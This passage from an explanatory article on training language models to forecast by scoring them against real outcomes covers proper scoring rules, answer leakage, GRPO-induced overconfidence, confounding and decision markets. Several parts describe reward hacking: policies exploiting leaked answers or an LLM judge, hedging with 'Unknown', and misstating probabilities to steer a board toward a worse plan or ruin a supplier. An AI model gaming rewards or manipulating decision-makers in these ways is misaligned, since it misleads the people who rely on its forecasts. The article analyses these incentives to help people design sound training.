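Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. A reward for landing on the correct side of 50 percent would not be strictly proper, because 0.6 and 0.9 would earn the same credit. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 0.99 to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, about four times as bad as a forecast of 0.5 would get, and the log score is −4.6, almost seven times as bad.

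Researchers also measure calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. To get the expected calibration error, researchers sort forecasts by probability into bins, usually ten, and average the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each bin. Calibration alone is not enough, because it doesn't require a forecaster to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 20 percent every time is perfectly calibrated.

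### Turning past events into questions about the future

Training would be far too slow if developers had to wait months for each reward. They avoid the wait by asking the model to forecast events that have already happened, but only after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its knowledge ends. The model doesn't know the results, but the developers can look them up. The pipeline usually has five steps.

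1. A language model or a prediction market (a site where people bet on events) supplies questions with definite answers.
2. Software picks a forecast date before the answer was known and blocks all information published later.
3. The policy reads what remains and writes several forecasts, each with its reasoning and a probability.
4. Software scores each forecast against the known outcome.
5. GRPO or a similar method updates the policy.

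In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date while betting was open and gave the model being trained news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 software-generated questions.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, did not use a market. It took news published up to a given date and generated questions about what would happen next. A separate language model with access to later news then determined what had happened. This model can make mistakes, but it never sees the policy's forecasts, so the policy can't learn to fool it as it can fool an LLM judge.

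In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wanted questions with more than two possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster with bad reasoning is still right about half the time, which makes the reward noisy. The team had a language model write three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected questions that were ambiguous or that the article didn't answer, and 52,183 of the nearly 745,000 questions passed all the checks.

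A company could build similar questions from its own industry's news, such as "When will a rival release a model?" The chance that the flaw causes an incident is harder to use as a question because it depends on whether the board releases the flawed model (see "Why good forecasts do not settle which option to choose").

### How the answers leak

If the policy can see the outcome, even indirectly, it learns to find the answer instead of forecasting. The question itself often leaks the outcome. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40 percent of their selected questions contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their policy worse at forecasting. Training helped once they removed the leaks, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

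Leaks also come from search. Publishers update old articles without changing the date, and later events affect which pages a search engine ranks first. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites, with a cutoff one month before each question's resolution date.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in May, and one asks whether a rival will release its model before December. That question can have resolved by May only if the rival has already released the model, so every such question in the collection has the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose original closing date had passed. They also showed the policy each training question only once, because it would already have learned the outcome by a second pass.

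The model's training data may also cover more events than its developer thinks. Qwen3, which several of these teams trained, has no official knowledge cutoff, so Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after its release in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* tested Qwen3 on forecasts dated from February 2025, so its training data could have included some of the events. The model had probably learned the outcomes of few of them, since before its forecasting training it scored about the same as always answering 0.5.

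Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes most of these risks. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. At 8 p.m. it gives the policy about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The policy searches the web and makes forecasts. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the policy.

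The drawback is that the outcome has to arrive within a day. On average, the system discarded 36 percent of the questions because it couldn't find an outcome in time. Some of these events had been postponed or canceled, so a policy trained this way may learn too little about delays, which matter a great deal in business.

FutureWorld also lets the policy visit prediction markets, where it could copy the crowd's probability instead of working out its own. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) blocked such sites for this reason in *Do Your Own Research*. When they let models see the market price, every model's forecasts moved toward it and none reliably beat it. There is no market price for a board's confidential decision, so an adviser that has learned to rely on one would be of little use.

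### What outcome training has achieved

The first experiments gave the policy a fixed set of articles or headlines. Afifi and colleagues instead let it do its own research during training, with up to three web searches per question and filters to block later information. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the policy to do research, and had it forecast each event on several dates. One resolved event can then provide rewards for several forecasts, each made with different information.

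The table gives Brier scores from three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |
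| Ye and colleagues | 230 events, several dates each | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Ye and colleagues | 343 events from the FutureX benchmark | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable because some sets of questions are harder than others. Ye and colleagues also calculated their score by adding up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

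Training improved the forecasts in every row, and the trained models matched or beat much larger ones in most rows. The lead over o1, then a leading OpenAI model, was small. It was statistically significant when the trained model combined seven forecasts, but not for a second model trained with a modified GRPO.

The 27 percent improvement on Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label* is the largest in relative terms, but part of it could come from the model learning to lean toward no. Most forecasting questions ask whether something notable will happen, and usually it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that 18.8 percent of the questions in one Metaculus tournament resolved yes. At that rate, a forecaster who answered 0.188 every time would score 0.153, better than the 0.179 of the model trained in *Future-as-Label*.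 The two sets of questions differ, so that baseline score may not apply to *Future-as-Label*. But *Future-as-Label* compared its model only with other language models, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better forecasting and how much from leaning toward no.

To test what their policy had learned, Ye and colleagues saved the articles it found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. Every model forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 points. The trained policy also used evidence better, beating the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles. But it led by 0.035 with no articles, so more than half of that advantage may come from better default probabilities rather than better reading.

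Training the policy to forecast each event on several dates also helped. A policy trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full method. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead (0.072) and smallest for those made within three days of the outcome (0.017). Letting the policy carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because each forecast was rewarded separately and the policy got no reward for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

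For open-ended questions, the Brier score needs an adjustment. The policy gives one answer and a probability p that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first tried this reward:

reward = 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

An honest forecaster whose best guess has a 5 percent chance of being right receives an average reward of only 0.0025, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40 percent of questions. When the team added one extra point for a right answer, the average reward for the same honest guess rose to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so reporting an honest probability still maximizes the average reward. A developer who wants an adviser to suggest unlikely but important possibilities would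 face the same problem of weak rewards for unlikely guesses.

### Why GRPO makes forecasters overconfident

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the training method preserves the size of the rewards. GRPO doesn't, because it divides them by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a policy's forecasts overconfident.

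For example, suppose the true chance that the rival releases is 0.7, and the policy outputs two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, no division | Advantage of 0.9, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival releases | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Rival doesn't release | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
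| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The honest forecast has the higher average reward, so without the division, training makes 0.9 slightly less likely. With the division, the large loss counts the same as the small gain, and because the gain comes more often, training makes 0.9 more likely. The same thing happens if the policy then samples 0.9 and 0.99, and nothing stops its forecasts from drifting further toward certainty. Larger groups weaken the effect, but Bereket and Leskovec show that it still appears once the forecasts begin to cluster around the true probability.

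They first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest value allowed, 0.01, when the true rate was below one half, and to the highest, 0.99, when it was above. The expected calibration error was 0.24, and removing the division cut it to 0.002. They then trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was about the same (67 and 68 percent), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

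Those models trained on the log score, but Turtel and colleagues saw a similar drift with the Brier score. After standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of their policy's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent without the division. In one example, the policy's output described Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event as extremely unlikely, then gave a probability of exactly zero. In controlled comparisons, Ye and colleagues found that the division made forecasts worse under both scores but barely changed how often the policy's top answer was right.

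Removing the division made Turtel and colleagues' policy mix Chinese into its English and write broken sentences, so they added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. Still, the change is easy to make, and the evidence consistently supports it. A strategic adviser trained with the division could report a 70 percent chance as a near certainty, and a board that believed it might not prepare for the other outcome.

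### How many questions a comparison needs

Chance makes it hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose every event has a 0.6 chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 0.6 while the other always says 0.7. When the event happens, the second forecaster scores better by 0.07. When it doesn't, the second scores worse by 0.13. The second forecaster therefore scores better on 60 percent of the questions, even though its average score is worse by 0.01.

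The standard deviation of this difference from one question to the next is 0.098, almost ten times the average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.098² / 0.01² ≈ 750 questions

The number falls quickly as the second forecaster's error grows.

| Second forecaster says | Average loss | Questions needed |
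|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | about 3,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | about 750 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | about 190 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | about 85 |

These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same product launch may all depend on one delay, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question. Ye and colleagues had 797 forecasts about 230 events, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole events instead of single forecasts.

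The main claim of Afifi and colleagues is that their trained policy finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 on 265 questions (lower is better). If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 0.1, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.006, three times the gap. Detecting a real difference of 0.002 would then take almost 20,000 questions. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the gap was 0.007 and the standard error would be about 0.01. The fair conclusion is a tie, which is still notable because the trained policy costs about one cent per question and Opus about 24 cents.

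But both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always answers 0.5. The questions were hard, because the team had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189 on them. Training improved calibration more clearly, cutting the policy's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions on which the policy submitted a forecast also rose, from 79 to nearly 100 percent.

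Noise affects training as well as testing. When an event's true chance is 0.6, the outcome pushes the policy toward higher probabilities six times in ten and toward lower ones four times in ten. Only the average over many similar questions points to 0.6, and rare strategic situations provide few similar questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a central difficulty and also warns that a policy can earn a good reward without reasoning well.

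In one of Afifi and colleagues' published examples, the policy had to forecast on June 11, 2026 whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filters blocked two pages that the policy tried to open, so it relied partly on an article about the 2024 election campaign. It gave a probability of 0.20, the meeting didn't happen, and the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04. If this had been a training question, the reward would have reinforced the use of an article almost two years out of date.

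### How AI compares with human forecasters

In 2024, several researchers claimed that language models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. Lee and colleagues recount that critics found too few questions in some of these tests. In others, the outcomes were already in the models' training data or could be found through search. ForecastBench avoids the second problem by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its summer 2024 round, where lower scores were better, superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast of the general public 0.121 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122.

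AI systems have improved much since then. According to Thinking Machines and Mantic, the best ones now rival the top humans in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for amateur and professional forecasters. They also report that training on outcomes raised the score of one of OpenAI's open models on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better), about level with the best general models. Mantic has an interest in the result because it sells forecasts and competes in the tournament.

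Tournament rankings also depend partly on luck. Lee and colleagues describe a Metaculus series that compares a combination of the best AI systems with about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions. By the calculation above, 100 independent questions are enough to reliably distinguish an honest forecast of 0.6 from one of about 0.87, but not from one of 0.7.

Models still trail the crowds on prediction markets. Turtel and colleagues' best model scored 0.190, against 0.151 for the Polymarket price (lower is better). On events from March to May 2026, every model that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the Polymarket crowd, and their own model gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the crowd did, on average. The comparison is demanding because a crowd averages out its members' errors and traders can use any source, while these models saw only a limited collection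 of news. The tests also left out the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence supports using AI forecasts alongside those of skilled people, but it doesn't show that an AI adviser should overrule a well-informed market.

### Other kinds of reasoning and longer horizons

Forecast training also improves calibration on tasks that don't involve forecasting. After training on news questions, Chandak and colleagues' model gave more accurate confidence levels on tests of factual knowledge and of science and other academic subjects. A developer could use this to make a model say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. The same habit would help a strategic adviser acknowledge the weak points in a memo.

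Better calibration doesn't mean better reasoning, however. Bereket and Leskovec point out that their well-calibrated models didn't necessarily reason carefully about uncertainty in the text they wrote before answering. The Brier score depends only on the final probability, just as the answer check in math training depends only on the final answer.

Skill at one type of forecast doesn't always carry over to another. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve Chandak and colleagues' model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added some yes-or-no questions to the training. But Han and colleagues trained three small models only on yes-or-no questions, and the models also improved on a mixed test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. None of these experiments tested whether forecast training leads to better plans or recommendations.

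There is even less evidence about long horizons. Afifi and colleagues' questions resolved within 90 days, and those in *Future-as-Label* within several weeks. Chandak and colleagues asked about events as late as 2028, but because those outcomes aren't known yet, they checked only whether the forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. Their paper reports improvements of 44 and 19 percent on two measures of consistency, while a post about the same project, *OpenForecaster*, gives 15 and 4 percent. The post also shows that forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent. Consistent forecasts can also all be wrong, and a forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50 percent chance would perfectly pass the check that probabilities add up to 1.

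The pipeline limits the forecast horizon. If a developer in October 2026 trains a model with a January 2026 knowledge cutoff, the longest forecast that can already have an outcome covers nine months. Training on three-year forecasts would require a model with a 2023 cutoff, which would be far weaker than current models. Lee and colleagues suggest using older events that a model recalls poorly, which would allow longer gaps between forecast and outcome. But a model that can't recall an event may still recall what followed from it, such as who was in office the next year, which can give away the answer.

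## Why good forecasts do not settle which option to choose

To compare releasing the model now with delaying for three months, the board needs to know how likely a serious incident is under each option. These are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of an outcome given that the board chooses a particular option.

A developer can use the Brier score to grade conditional forecasts, but only for the option the board takes. If the board delays, a memo gets the same reward whether it put the risk of releasing at 1 percent or at 60 percent. So the model learns about each option only from the companies that chose it, and companies don't choose at random.

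### How a perfect forecaster can favor the wrong option

Suppose 1,000 companies each find a flaw like the board's shortly before a release. The flaw is serious in 40 percent of cases. Delaying the release halves the risk of an incident, from 60 to 30 percent if the flaw is serious and from 10 to 5 percent if it isn't. Each company's board knows whether its flaw is serious. Because delays are expensive, the boards delay in 90 percent of the serious cases but only 10 percent of the others.

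| Flaw | Board's choice | Companies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Delay | 360 | 108 |
| Serious | Release | 40 | 24 |
| Not serious | Delay | 60 | 3 |
| Not serious | Release | 540 | 54 |

If all 1,000 companies had delayed, 150 of them, or 15 percent, would have had an incident. If all had released, 300, or 30 percent, would have had one. Delay therefore halves the risk. But of the 420 companies that actually delayed, 111 had an incident, or 26 percent, and of the 580 that released, 78 had one, or 13 percent. A policy with no information about how serious each flaw is gets the best possible average Brier score by forecasting exactly 26 and 13 percent. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a board that read them as the effects of its choice would wrongly conclude that delay doubles the risk.

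The seriousness of the flaw is a confounder because it affects both whether a company delays and whether an incident follows. Statisticians write P(incident | delay) for the risk among companies that delayed, and P(incident | do(delay)) for the risk if someone made every company delay. A model trained by scoring its forecasts against records of past decisions learns P(incident | delay), but a board deciding whether to delay needs P(incident | do(delay)).

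A strong predictor of an outcome can have little effect on it. The blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk only a little.

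Even with correct risk estimates, the directors have to weigh the harm of an incident against the harm of a delay. A delay that cuts the risk of an incident from 30 to 15 percent is worthwhile only if an incident would be more than about seven times as bad as the delay, and the directors may disagree about how to count harm to users.

### The dispute over decision markets

Economists have long argued about this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson of George Mason University described in 1999. Traders might bet on a company's share price in two markets, one where bets count only if the board fires the chief executive and one where they count only if it doesn't. The organizer refunds the bets on the option not taken. If the price is higher in the first market, the board has a reason to fire the chief executive. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

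Dynomight (2022) argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that prices in conditional prediction markets show only correlations. In one market, which used points instead of money, traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Together with related markets, this implied a chance of about 5 percent if it did not. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to lead to war. But they may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other dangerous steps too.

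Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In an example from Dynomight, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to choose now. But a trader who expects others to discover the truth about coin B should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organizer will flip A instead, and the trader will get a refund.

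Bolton Bailey ran this experiment with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. An organizer can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer a third option at each step, to decide later.

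A commenter on Dynomight's post gave a different defense, arguing that a trader whose bid would put an option in the lead can't count on a refund and so should bid only what the option is worth. If so, the market may misprice the losing options and still pick the right winner. That would somewhat reassure a board that follows the market automatically, but it would be less useful to a board that wants to know how much risk a delay would remove.

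Hanson and Dynomight agree that conditional prices mislead when the people deciding know something the traders don't. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says he thinks this rarely reverses the market's advice completely, and the designer of a market can set rules that make a reversal rarer. But a developer who trains a model on past decisions can't ask the boards that made them to reveal what they knew. Dynomight's criticism is therefore more serious for this kind of training than for a well-run market.

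### Telling the forecaster what the board knew

The most direct remedy is to include the board's information in the prompt. If the prompt states how serious the flaw is, the policy can learn all four risks separately. Averaging each option's two risks, weighted 40 percent for serious flaws and 60 percent for others, then gives the correct overall risks of 15 and 30 percent.

This works only if the information is nearly complete. Suppose the boards know how serious the flaw is, but the policy has only a test report that is sometimes wrong. The table shows the average risk the policy would report for each option after taking the test report into account.

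| What the policy sees | Risk with delay | Risk with release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about seriousness | 26% | 13% |
| A report that is right 80% of the time | 24% | 16% |
| A report that is right 90% of the time | 21% | 19% |
| A report that is right 95% of the time | 19% | 22% |
| The seriousness itself | 15% | 30% |

Even with a report that is right nine times in ten, release still looks slightly safer than delay, because the boards' choices reflect information that the report lacks. When a board delays despite a reassuring report, the flaw is probably worse than the report indicates.

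Adding information can also make the estimates worse. If the prompt mentions that customers complained in the first month, the model can't estimate the full effect of the release, because the complaints may be part of that effect. Dynomight warns that controlling for the right variables and no others is usually hard and sometimes impossible. Asking only about outcomes that come after the decision keeps the model from mistaking an outcome for a cause of the decision, but a hidden confounder can still affect both the decision and the outcome.

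This remedy is partly feasible for a one-off decision about AI. The board can give its adviser the full test results and ask for forecasts immediately before it votes, as Hanson recommends for markets. The training examples are harder to fix because news stories rarely include a company's internal test reports. A policy trained on those stories may have learned that delays are a sign of trouble. A developer could check for this by changing the stated reason for the delay. If the policy forecasts the same high risk when a court orders the delay for an unrelated reason, it is probably still treating delay as evidence of a serious flaw.

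### Choosing at random some of the time

Choosing randomly breaks the link between the flaw and the decision. It also removes the incentive to mislead that arises when forecasts determine the board's choice. Suppose a policy's best estimates are that plan X has a 60 percent chance of making a profit and plan Y has a 10 percent chance. The board always picks the plan with the higher forecast. If the policy forecasts honestly, the board picks X and the policy's average Brier score is 0.24. If the policy instead gives X a 5 percent chance, the board picks Y and the average score improves to 0.09. The policy gets more reward for steering the board toward the plan more likely to fail, because that plan's outcome is easier to predict.

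A symmetric scoring rule, such as the Brier score, treats success and failure alike. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no such rule gives forecasters good incentives when the decision-maker always takes the option most likely to succeed. They found asymmetric rules that work for a single expert, but in a market with several traders, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), which applies decision markets to learning algorithms, also warns against always choosing the option with the best forecast.

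The standard solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters then don't even need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that no option has a zero chance. The scorer divides each score by the probability of the choice that produced it, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting:

weighted score = score / (probability of choosing that option) if the option is chosen, and 0 if it isn't

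If the board has a 10 percent chance of choosing an option, the forecast for that option is scored only one time in ten, but each score is multiplied by ten. Its average score is therefore the same as if the board were certain to choose the option.

The same weights would correct the example with 1,000 companies if the boards had rolled dice to decide when to depart from their usual choice. The chance of delay was 90 percent in serious cases and 10 percent in other cases, and the chance of release was 10 percent and 90 percent. The weighted number of incidents is therefore 108/0.9 + 3/0.1 = 150 for delay and 24/0.1 + 54/0.9 = 300 for release. Out of 1,000 companies, these match the true risks of 15 and 30 percent. Without dice, a developer would have to estimate the probabilities from what the boards knew, which brings back the problem of missing information.

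Standard GRPO would undo this correction. All sixteen memos for a case concern the same board and the same choice, so the weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same number. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. A developer who uses these weights therefore has to remove the division. The division also makes forecasters overconfident.

Random choices can select the worse option, so Dynomight suggests making them rarely. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 19 of the numbers, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely, and may use the market's prices. On the other number, the bets count and a coin flip decides. A tester needs about 118 random delays and 118 random releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 15 percent and a 30 percent risk. If only one choice in 20 is random, that takes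 about 4,700 decisions.

Hanson proposes a version that randomly rejects about 5 percent of the changes an organization has decided to make. Skipping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one, and a random delay is easier to defend than the random release of a flawed AI model. In the example, 580 companies planned to release. Their risk was 13.4 percent, and it would have been 6.7 percent if they had all delayed, so comparing the randomly delayed companies with the rest would show that delay halves the risk. As one of Hanson's readers noted, the forecast has to be conditional on a random rejection, because ordinary delays are still confounded. Also, 5 percent of 580 is only 29 companies, with about two incidents among them, which is far too few to measure the risk.

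A board can't learn from randomizing a decision it makes only once. Randomization could help only if many organizations randomized similar choices and shared the results, and companies are unlikely to do this with their most important AI releases. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* also points out that the method works only for people who agree to take part. A board that wants to know what would happen if its rival released first can't make the rival randomize its decision.

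### Natural experiments and smaller decisions

Sometimes a decision comes down to chance without anyone planning it. Dynomight describes Hanson's idea of a market on the effects of electing a president, where bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that luck decides who wins. Similarly, an AI company might delay every model whose failure rate in testing exceeds 2 percent. Models at 1.9 and 2.1 percent are probably about equally dangerous, so the difference in their later incidents is mostly due to the delay. But this comparison only shows the effect on borderline models, and a model with a much worse flaw might benefit more or less from a delay. Close calls can also be unusual, as when a narrow election result leads to riots that a clear one wouldn't have caused.

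Natural experiments are more realistic than randomized releases because no one has to take a risk for the sake of the data. But a developer needs access to test scores from many companies with the same kind of rule. If engineers can rerun a test until the model passes, models just below the cutoff are no longer comparable with those just above it.

The board's most practical remedy is to break the strategy into smaller decisions. It could release the new model to a random tenth of its customers, rather than to everyone or no one, and compare their problems with those of customers still using the old model. The company then repeats the choice thousands of times, once for each customer, and can score every forecast about complaints or faulty answers within weeks. The board can also stop the release at each stage.

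Small releases reveal little about effects that reach everyone at once, and they don't show how a rival will respond to a full release. A disaster that happens once in a million uses may not appear in a trial with 10,000 customers. If a single incident could be catastrophic, even the first stage may be too dangerous, and the adviser would then have to estimate the most important risk from engineering evidence and judgment.

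A related approach is to have experts forecast a proxy, meaning something that gives the board useful information about the options before it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests this so that the decision-maker can choose an action without randomizing. The proxy might be the result of an independent safety test that the board will run whatever it decides. This forecast can always be scored, but its usefulness depends on how well the test results predict real incidents.

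### Testing language models on interventions

In a simulated world, a researcher can run the same situation with and without a change and compare the outcomes. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilization's treasury, and continued the game to see the outcome. All nine models in the comparison made some use of the information about the change. The researchers call these trials demonstrations because they covered only two kinds of change.

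A larger test found that models greatly misjudge the size of such effects. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds. They used eleven kinds of change, including to a civilization's treasury, its cities and its leader's personality. For each one they ran the game with the change, without it, and with a placebo that should have had almost no effect. They scored the predicted effects with a measure called capture:

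capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects)

A perfect forecaster has a capture score of 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds two cities and a model predicts five, the error is three and the capture score is −0.5.

All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, so a forecaster who ignored every change would have beaten them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, while nine models scored below −0.3. Chance events in the game limited the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they can't explain negative scores. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. But they reacted about as strongly to the placebos as to the real changes, and an adviser with this weakness would greatly overstate how much a board's choice matters.

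Better background knowledge helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored −0.60 by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual of Freeciv's rules and regularities. It also predicted effects better when it wrote a small simulation of the game world and ran it 50 times, although that test covered only 30 decision points. A company could give its adviser a model of how its customers behave, but nobody has a manual for that company's market as accurate as the one for Freeciv.

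Li and colleagues then had four of the models advise another AI player. The gain in the table compares the player's results using each adviser's advice with its results using plans it had reviewed by itself. The other three columns show how far each adviser got from a baseline to an estimated best possible score, as a percentage of that distance.

| Adviser | Gain from advice | Hidden facts | Ordinary forecasts | Effects of changes |
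|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 19.7 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 2.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 |

Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting but gave the worst advice. The four advisers rank in the same order by the gains from their advice as by their scores for inferring hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is. In the board's case, the hidden fact is how serious the flaw is. But four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, and these games have fixed rules and simple computer opponents.

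Both projects tested models without training them on interventions, but the same paired games could provide training rewards for both options. Researchers can also get this kind of reward outside games when experiments are easy to run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has a model predict how much a proposed experiment will improve on a reference result, and researchers can check the prediction by running the experiment. They can rarely test strategic decisions this directly.

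### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* distinguishes ordinary prediction markets, which don't affect the event, from decision markets, which do. An influential adviser resembles a decision market. If it warns of an incident and the board adds safeguards that prevent one, the warning gets a bad Brier score even though it was useful.

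Suppose the board adds safeguards whenever the adviser puts the risk above 20 percent, and the safeguards cut the risk from 30 to 5 percent. No forecast can then be accurate, because the risk stays at 30 percent if the adviser forecasts 20 percent or less, and falls to 5 percent if the adviser forecasts more.

| Forecast | What the board does | Actual risk | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
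| 5% | Releases without safeguards | 30% | 0.27 |
| 21% | Adds safeguards | 5% | 0.07 |
| 30% | Adds safeguards | 5% | 0.11 |

A policy trained on these results would learn to output 21 percent, the smallest whole number that triggers the safeguards. The board gets a good outcome here, but the number is no longer an estimate of the risk either with the safeguards or without them.

In other cases, rewarding accurate forecasts encourages harm. If an adviser publicly gives a supplier a 95 percent chance of failing, customers may leave and make that forecast accurate. If the adviser says 10 percent, customers may stay and make that accurate too. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.05 for the first forecast and 0.09 for the second, so the adviser gets more reward for the forecast that ruins the supplier.

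Training on past events avoids this problem because the policy's forecasts come too late to affect them. The problem returns when a developer trains on the results of live advice. The developer can reduce it by having the policy make separate forecasts that nobody at the company sees until the outcome is known, and rewarding only those. Conditional forecasts also help, since "30 percent if we release without safeguards" can remain correct after the board adds safeguards, but that forecast can't then be scored because the release it describes never happened.

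When boards usually follow an adviser's recommendations, those recommendations also determine which options produce data. If the adviser wrongly predicts that delaying a release won't help, its clients will stop delaying, and no new outcomes will correct the mistake. Occasionally delaying a release at random would then provide more useful data than another hundred releases without a delay.

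## Records of past choices and simulated contests

Boards rarely delay a release at random, so developers seldom get clean evidence of how the option a board rejected would have turned out. Two substitutes are much more plentiful. The first is records of what institutions selected, such as the articles journals accepted, which teach a model what people chose. The second is results from games or simulations scored by software, which teach it what wins under rules a designer wrote.

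### Learning from what journals accepted

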